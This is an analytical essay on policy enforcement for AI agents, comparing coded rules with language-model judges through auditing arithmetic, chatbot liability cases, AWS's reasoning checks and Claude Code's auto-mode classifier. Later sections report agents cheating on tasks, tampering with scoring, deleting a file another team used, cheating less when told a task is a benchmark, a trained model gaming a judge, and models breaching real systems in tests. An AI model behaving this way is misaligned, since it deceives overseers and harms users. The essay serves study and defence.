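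Exact replay also takes some preparation. For example, the refund rule written in Rego reads the current time and the shop's order records. If an auditor reran a January refund decision in June, the order would be too old and the rule would refuse the refund. So the log has to include the time of the decision, the order records as they stood then, and the version of any interceptor that supplied facts.

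Suppose an auditor reruns the judge 20 times on the same prompt and gets 14 declines and six referrals. The auditor knows that the applicant's result depended partly on chance, but still doesn't know what led to the original decline. The sensible response is to send the application to an underwriter and look for similar ones.

### Test sets, samples and fixed versions

A lender can make a judge's record much closer to the engine's by fixing the model version and logging which version answered. These steps guard against the silent switches Yang found, but a fixed version can still give different answers on different runs. If a lender's judge were as steady as the main one in Im's study, a second run of 10,000 decisions would change about 180 of them. The vendor may also have retired that version by the time an applicant complains, and then the lender can't rerun the decision under its original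 conditions.

Rerunning a fixed set of already decided applications catches changes in the judge's behavior. If a change causes the judge to get 1% of such cases wrong, the chance that 300 independent cases include at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the 10,000 decisions a language model made last month at random, has staff decide them again, and finds no errors. The auditor can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate was below 1%. But nearly 100 of the decisions could still be wrong, and the sample doesn't show which ones. The auditor should therefore also check cases where errors are more likely, such as those with irregular incomes or debts close to the limit.

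Auditors also need to sample cases decided by coded rules. If an agent keeps entering take-home pay instead of gross pay, comparing a sample of entries with payslips would reveal the error, but testing the decision table would not. Auditors therefore have to do much the same work under either approach when checking facts gathered from documents.

The remaining difference is how much an auditor can establish about the rules themselves. Twelve tests cover every applicant the loan table can receive, so an auditor can establish exactly how it treats all of them and find any gaps in the table. With a language-model judge, the auditor can only estimate how often it decides correctly on applicants like those in the sample. That may be good enough for goodwill refunds, but it is harder to accept for a legal requirement such as a minimum age, where one line of code would provide certainty.

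### Whether a stated reason is evidence

The judge's paragraph about high debts can still help an auditor. If it reads "debt payments are 50% of a monthly income of $4,200", the auditor can check that figure against the payslip and see that the judge used the wrong income. This works even if the judge wrote the paragraph to justify a decision it had already reached, because the auditor doesn't have to trust its account of how it decided.

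The paragraph is much weaker evidence that high debts caused the decision. Comparing 50% with 45% is so simple that a judge could do it before producing any text.

The lender's own instructions can also make the text less informative. If the prompt forbids any mention of an applicant's postcode, the judge may still give the postcode weight but leave it out of the text, where the auditor could have noticed it. It is safer to remove the postcode before the application reaches the judge.

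None of this proves that judges usually give false reasons, and the text can still expose a mistake, so a lender should keep it.

Stated reasons are more useful if the judge returns separate fields for details such as the income it used, the share of income that goes to debts, and the clause it applied. Software can then recalculate the share and flag an application that was declined for high debts when the share is only 42%. But a clause that software can check this thoroughly probably belongs in the decision table. For a clause like the refund shop's goodwill rule, software can at least confirm that the promise the judge cites is in the contact log, and a person can decide whether breaking it was unfair.

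Human underwriters also write notes that may not match their real reasons. An auditor who doubts a note can check whether the same underwriter approved other applicants with similar debts. The auditor can test a language-model judge more closely by changing one fact in the application and running it again 20 times, which wouldn't work with an underwriter, who would remember the first attempt.

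## When a chatbot misstates the policy

An auditor who checks every refund and loan decision can still miss an expensive mistake, because an agent can mislead a customer without taking any action. The best-known dispute over such a mistake was about an airline's bereavement fares.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but under the policy on that page, Air Canada didn't accept requests once the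 trip was over.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the lower fare on November 17, but the airline refused. One of its representatives later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Moffatt then took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. It also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) says the airline argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". But the tribunal used those words to summarize what the airline's position implied, and called it "a remarkable submission".

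The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **A misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer was inconsistent with the airline's own page.
3. **Negligence.** Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It couldn't explain why customers should trust the page more, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another.
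4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision's total for the fares Moffatt paid is $10 too low and its total for the reduced fares is $10 too high.

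The case has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and the law academic Steve Hedley called this one "low-level" and superficially analyzed (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and someone could have written the wrong answer into a script.

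### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who asked customer support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reported. The email said Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI bot. Customers had begun cancelling by the time cofounder Michael Truell apologized and attributed the logouts to a bug, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

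Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a written rule, while Cursor's stated a policy on a subject for which the company had no rule. A check for contradictions alone could have caught Air Canada's error but not Cursor's.

### Two German rulings in 2026

On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, the clinic would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The court prohibited the claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling wasn't final as of June.

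After a consumer group complained, the clinic added a prompt instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as evidence that the clinic controlled what its chatbot said and could have prevented the error earlier.

A Munich court also held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because the summaries are Google's own words (Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves, according to Bastian (2026). Google describes the errors as isolated and plans to challenge the judgment (TechCentral (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*).

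*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper had found no similar US decision on a company's customer chatbot. It also notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", although they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

These cases give companies different reasons to check a chatbot's answers. Air Canada lost partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care, so records of careful testing might have helped it. Such records would have helped Aesthetify less. The law firm MME (2026) reads the Hamm ruling to mean that, at least in unfair-competition law, whoever puts a chatbot on a website bears the risk that it will make things up.

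### Checking statements as well as actions

A gate on tool calls wouldn't have stopped either chatbot's error, because neither chatbot misused a tool. Even if Cursor's bot sent its email through a tool, it was allowed to email that customer, and only the email's content was wrong.

A gate on actions can even escalate the dispute. Air Canada's staff applied the written policy correctly when they refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal over that refusal. If the refund shop's agent promises a customer a refund on day 120, the Cedar rule will block the payment and the shop will break its promise.

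The simplest remedy is a fixed answer. When a customer asks about bereavement fares, for example, software recognizes the topic and returns text that the policy's owner has approved. This works well for common questions, but the software can pick the wrong topic, and any error in the text reaches everyone who asks. If Air Canada's chatbot ran on a script, it was already giving fixed answers.

Another remedy is for the chatbot to find the relevant passage in the policy and quote it. Ordinary code can confirm that the quotation matches the source word for word. The quotation has to be the answer itself, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page and the airline still lost. In Cursor's case, the bot would have found no passage about device limits and could have passed the question to a person.

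An accurate quotation from a policy can still mislead if it omits an exception that appears elsewhere. One airline's policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions. If the airline had refused to let a passenger board, the opening sentence alone would give that passenger the wrong answer.

When a customer asks about a particular order, the shop can run its coded refund rule and have the agent report the result. The answer then matches what the gate will do, as long as the agent doesn't soften a denial. Running the rule doesn't help with general questions, such as whether the shop accepts late returns of recalled products.

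A model judge can check draft answers to general questions against the policy before customers see them. It would need to reject answers that the policy doesn't support, as well as those that contradict it, or it would let through made-up rules like the one in the Cursor case.

### Turning an answer into logic

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answer with a formal version of the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works:

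1. Before the chatbot goes live, a language model turns the policy document into logical rules. The rules use variables, such as whether a trip is over, and each variable has a description in plain English.
2. When the chatbot drafts an answer, several models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer asserts about it).
3. Software measures how many of the translations agree in meaning. If too few do, it returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.
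4. Otherwise, a solver compares the premises and claims with the rules.

The solver returns VALID if the rules and premises guarantee the claim, and INVALID if they contradict it. It returns SATISFIABLE if the claim could be true or false depending on facts the answer leaves out, and IMPOSSIBLE if the premises contradict the rules or each other.

The service only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to withhold a bad answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also warns that the checks work only in English and don't protect against prompt injection.

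### The bereavement answer as a test case

Suppose Air Canada had turned its page into these two rules:

```
;; No bereavement rate once the trip is over
(=> travelCompleted
    (not eligibleForBereavementRate))

;; A bereaved customer who applies before then can have it
(=> (and deathInImmediateFamily (not travelCompleted))
    eligibleForBereavementRate)
```

The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the bereavement rate. A correct translation has the premises `deathInImmediateFamily = true` and `travelCompleted = true`, and the claim `eligibleForBereavementRate = true`. The first rule makes such a customer ineligible, so the solver returns INVALID along with that rule. The company's software can send the rule back to the chatbot, which should rewrite its answer to tell Moffatt to apply before flying. No variable covers the 90-day window, so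 the service should list that part of the answer as untranslated.

The solver's logic is reliable, but the result depends on the translation and the rules:

| What goes wrong | Verdict on the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | INVALID |
| The translation leaves out "already travelled" | SATISFIABLE |
| The models disagree about what counts as a completed trip | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| The rules don't mention completed trips | VALID |

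The disagreement in the third row could easily happen, because Moffatt applied after the flight to Toronto but a day before the flight home. The tribunal didn't discuss whether the trip was complete at that point. A precise description of `travelCompleted` would settle the question.

When the verdict is SATISFIABLE, AWS suggests rewriting the answer, asking the customer for the missing facts, or sending the answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete. That caveat would have been little use to Moffatt, who needed to know that the deadline was the end of the trip.

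The case in the last row is the most dangerous because the false answer comes with a proof. It would happen if the model that wrote the rules missed the sentence about completed trips. Models also make this kind of omission when they translate policies into Cedar. AWS provides a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, which should help a reviewer find sentences that no rule covers.

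The models can also agree on a wrong translation, which may still happen to produce the right verdict. A test that checks only verdicts would miss such cases, but Sankar and colleagues cite research on detecting them.

The service would probably have had no variable matching Cursor's invented rule, so it should have reported the rule as untranslated. If the same email had stated a real rule correctly, the service could have marked that part VALID. A company therefore has to treat untranslated claims as a reason to stop an answer, even when everything else in it passes.

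### What "99% accuracy" measures

When AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). In a test by the company's own researchers, the service recognized about 15% of correct answers, although most readers would take the advertised figure to mean that it recognizes nearly all of them.

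That test is in An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They checked 563 answers about policy documents three times each, using rules that no person had corrected. Their main measure is what they call soundness:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

The service approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 checks, a soundness of 99.4%. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100%, so the researchers also report the share of correct answers that the service approved.

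| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges that must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |

When the service used only one translation, it performed about as well as the three judges, so most of its advantage in avoiding false approvals seems to come from requiring the translations to agree. The researchers created the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a "yes", so real chatbot errors may be harder or easier to catch.

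Soundness also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which was a third in this test. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and the error rates in the table still applied, the service would approve about 9 wrong answers and the Sonnet judge about 44. Both would exceed the researchers' target of 99% soundness, but the service would hold back about 8,100 correct answers and the judge about 4,300.

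The researchers consider the low approval rate acceptable because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service marked VALID from 9% to 46%, but the service's own verdicts aren't independent evidence that the answers became correct. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every revision needs another check. The delay may be worthwhile for a mortgage question, but most shops would do better with approved answers to their most common questions and a language-model judge or a clerk for the rest.

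In a trial on Ryanair's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut false approvals from two to none. The trial included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also seen some of the test questions while making corrections. The work took several person-hours, partly because the policy was unclear on points such as whether a death on the day of travel counts the same as a death before it.

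## Whether enforcement should move into model judgment as models improve

Spending hours correcting rules by hand is easier to justify if the company will use those rules for years. If next year's models can apply a refund policy as well as a careful clerk, a company that codes its policy now may soon want to remove the code. It could instead leave the policy in prose and rely on each new model to apply it better than the last.

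Scores on τ-bench and its successors have certainly risen since 2024, although some of the gain may come from fixing faulty tasks.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Suppose the shop's agent attempts 10,000 refunds a month, and a coded gate blocks every refund that breaks the policy but also 1% of the good ones. If 5% of the attempts break the policy, the gate blocks 500 bad refunds and about 100 good ones. With a better agent that breaks the policy in 0.1% of attempts, the gate blocks 10 bad refunds and still about 100 good ones.

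The gate is worth keeping as long as

$$v \, c_v > f \, c_f$$

where $v$ is the share of attempts that break the policy, $f$ is the share that the gate wrongly blocks, and $c_v$ and $c_f$ are the costs of each error. If a bad refund costs $200 and a wrong block costs $5 of a clerk's time, the gate saves $2,000 a month and costs $500, even with the better agent. If each wrong block loses the shop $50 of future business, the gate costs $5,000 and the shop should remove it.

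This is a good argument against rules that approximate a vague clause, or that a model drafted badly. The generated guards that Kang and colleagues tested cut Sonnet 4.6's success but slightly raised that of GPT 5.4, a weaker agent on those tasks. The argument is much weaker against the $200 limit. A rule that compares two numbers and looks up an approval almost never blocks a good refund, so it stays worthwhile even if the agent rarely exceeds the limit without approval. Better models should also draft better rules, which would lower $f$ as well as $v$.

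### How auto mode checks a command

The largest move towards model judgment so far is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer to approve each command that might do harm. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would let a language model decide instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. A proposed action goes through these steps:

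1. Permission rules run first. A developer can forbid recursive deletes outright, for example, or always allow a code formatter.
2. Auto mode suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes, such as one that permits every Python command. The rule applies again when the developer leaves auto mode.
3. Reading files, searching them and editing files inside the project go ahead without a further check.
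4. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a model judge with more than twenty default rules about what to block. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about the case and decides again.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer goes back to approving actions by hand.

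The classifier reads the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also hides what the tools return, because planted text usually arrives that way. The classifier did worse in tests when it saw both. But without them, it can't tell whether an agent trying to delete a job called "abc123" looked up the name or guessed it.

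Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles a `forbid` rule in Cedar, except that a model still has to recognize that a command sends data out. In tests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out.

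A coding agent is close to the best case for model judgment because a command line accepts any program the agent can write, whereas a refund tool takes three arguments. An agent can put a deletion in a script with a harmless name and then run it. The classifier has instructions to judge what the script would do, while a rule that matches text would need a pattern for every way the agent could disguise the deletion.

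### The rules that developers wrote for themselves

Anthropic found that developers approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they can say no, but permission prompts are small and come dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Many users have stopped reading the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules for tools like Python that allow nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, so either about half or about a quarter of all users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

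Hadarean and Tristan of AWS also argued that people get tired of approving actions, but concluded that companies need coded rules. The figures fit either conclusion, because developers were escaping constant requests for their attention. They could also do so easily, since they controlled their own settings. In contrast, neither the refund shop's customers nor its agent can edit its Cedar rules.

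The shop's managers can, though, and they will want to if legitimate refunds keep getting blocked. A manager who raises the $200 limit to $2,000 after a week of complaints is doing much the same as a developer who allows every Python command. Cedar's analysis would label that edit "more permissive", which would at least give somebody a chance to object.

### What the test with 1,053 people compared

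To find out whether the classifier does better than people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

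People caught fewer of the commands that should have been blocked as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed, so asking a person to confirm whatever the classifier allows would have caught very few of its mistakes.

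The testers worked in a practice environment, where a careless approval had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this test, and a classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%.

In the earlier account, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what somebody asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as approving more than they did. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A judge in the refund shop would have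 the same problem interpreting a customer's "yes".

Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also brought in outsiders. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks to test the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the classifier, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

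These tests compare the classifier with tired people or with no check. None of them ran the same commands through well-written coded rules, so the results don't establish that a company should replace such rules with a judge. Companies that use auto mode haven't replaced their coded rules with it. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, still use their settings to block the most dangerous commands. Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a proxy that limits what they may do. One of its engineers leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

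### Low error rates across many agents

A model judge that missed one unapproved refund in 1,000 during testing would do better than most clerks, but its miss rate could be higher in actual use. A customer who finds a sentence that persuades the judge can use it again and post it online.

One model may also serve thousands of agents, so if it misinterprets the goodwill clause, the same mistake may occur in every store on the same day, whereas a clerk's mistake affects that clerk's customers. Yang found that judges tend to miss the same actions, so adding a judge from another company helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

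Coded rules repeat their errors even more consistently than models do, so repetition alone isn't a reason to prefer them, but they are easier to fix. Anthropic tried to stop its classifier from reading too much into users' words by rewriting the prompt, but every wording it tried made the classifier worse overall.

### How far behavior varies between models

The argument for moving enforcement into model judgment as models improve assumes that a newer model will behave at least as well as the one it replaces. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space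 in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They measure the agent's own behavior, not a separate judge's, so they matter most to a company that relies on the agent to police itself. If such a company switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, the cheating rate on tasks like these would rise from one run in 125 to about five in eight. A coded refund limit would work the same way under either model.

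Newer versions don't always cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute ran three successive OpenAI models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences this small could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute concluded cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is.

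Written instructions help, but not enough to rely on. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. They cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Good test results may also not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one setting, but a company that tests an agent on obviously artificial refunds could see fewer policy violations than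 it would with real ones.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. An agent trained to refuse unapproved refunds in a chat window might still issue one while working through a spreadsheet. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, auditors may therefore learn less from their written reasoning about why they acted.

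### Training against a model judge

A company might try to improve an agent's judgment by training it on a judge's verdicts. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of training, and its experiment suggests what could go wrong. A small model was trained to pose as a customer and get an airline-booking agent to break any of 20 policies, with a reward for each violation it provoked. Code detected violations of 16 policies, and a language-model judge helped score the other four, including one that requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking.

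During training with one method, the number of confirmation violations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302. A coded check for booking changes made without prior confirmation found no violations among them. The booking agent had hardly changed any bookings. The small model had learned to produce conversations that the judge mistook for violations. Another method, which uses only the ranking of the attempts and ignores the size of their scores, showed no such rise.

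Two of the researchers then labeled 208 of the judge's cases by hand and disagreed on only one. The judge matched their labels 39.6% of the time and flagged 77% of the cases, compared with the researchers' 20%. It had seemed dependable before this check because it gave the same label more than 90% of the time when rerun on the same case.

This judge was unusually poor, and Mishra and colleagues trained the pretend customer, not the booking agent. Training an agent to satisfy a judge would instead push it towards refunds that the judge wrongly accepts, and the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen. The experiment still gives the refund shop a reason to keep its coded checks even if it trains an agent with a judge, and to leave some of those checks out of the training. Mishra and colleagues found the problem because they had a check that the small model hadn't learned to exploit.

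### Training the policy into the model

Some researchers have tried training the policy into the model so that the agent no longer has to read it. Liu and colleagues replaced the policy text in the prompt with a short identifier. They trained models on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it, invented situations governed by its rules, and up to 30,000 worked examples. This cut input length by up to 97.3%, which matters for a company whose manual runs to 50,000 tokens.

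They then tested what happened when the policy changed. The table shows success on policies with the most deeply nested conditions, using the full 30,000 examples:

| Model and task | Policy in the prompt | Policy trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original policy | 1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, original policy | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B, new instructions override part of the policy | 53% | 25% |
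| Qwen3-32B, new policy replaces the old one | 53% | 5% |

Training helped the model that could barely use a written policy, but not the one that already could. When the policy changed, the trained model did far worse than one that read the new text. If the shop cut its refund window from 90 days to 60, a trained agent might well keep allowing refunds on day 75. More worked examples also lowered Qwen3-32B's score on questions about the policy from 59 out of 100 to 13. It had apparently learned to carry out the tasks without retaining the rules.

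These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and better training might fix some of this. For now the approach suits a policy that rarely changes. It also leaves enforcement to the agent, so the company would still want a gate wherever a mistake would be unacceptable.

### Reasons and firm rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, in training to set out how Claude should behave. An earlier version listed separate principles. The current one explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that Claude can handle cases nobody foresaw, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes ones. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

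Two experiments on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* offer some evidence that explanations help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, teaching models the content of a document like this improved how well later training carried over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better.

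The refund shop could write its policy the same way, with a purpose for each clause and a short list of limits that no purpose can override. But a model learns the constitution's firm rules and can fail to apply them. A company can keep the same division and put the limits in code.

### When the boundary and the judgment both failed

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. They came across evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on with the task. Lindsey cites investigations of incidents like these as a reason the interpretability team changed its priorities.

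A company could take this as a warning about coded limits, since a misconfigured boundary gives no protection. It is also a warning about judgment, because the models had the information they needed to stop. The two safeguards failed together partly because both depended on the belief that the test was sealed off.

But the boundary was easier to test than the models' judgment. Before starting, an engineer could have tried to connect to an outside address from inside the test system, and a successful connection would have exposed the mistake. No single trial could have shown that the models would stop if they noticed something wrong.

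### One policy, coded and judged

Nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle how much enforcement to move into model judgment. Kang and colleagues compared a language-model judge with coded guards, but a model wrote the guards and all the agents came from one period. Zhang and colleagues found that their gate clearly helped only the older of two Qwen models. That fits the argument for moving enforcement, but they didn't compare the gate with a judge. Yang tested several judges against coded rules, but on computer commands rather than a company's policy.

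A better test would start with one real policy and a set of proposed actions that its owner has labeled permitted or forbidden. An engineer would code the clauses that can be coded, and the owner would review the code. The judge would get the policy text, and both checks would get the same records. The researchers would then keep the coded rules fixed, rerun the judge with each new model from several companies, and report missed violations and false blocks for each clause. They should also change a clause partway through to see how much the change disrupts each approach, and pay people to try to get forbidden refunds past both checks.

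For the researchers to be 95% confident that a judge misses fewer than one forbidden action in 1,000, the test would have to include about 3,000 forbidden actions, and the judge would have to catch them all. Yang's three sets together had 560.

Whether enforcement should move into model judgment probably depends on the clause. A model judge that improved every year could soon apply the goodwill clause better than any list of coded cases, but it can at best match a line of code in enforcing the $200 limit.
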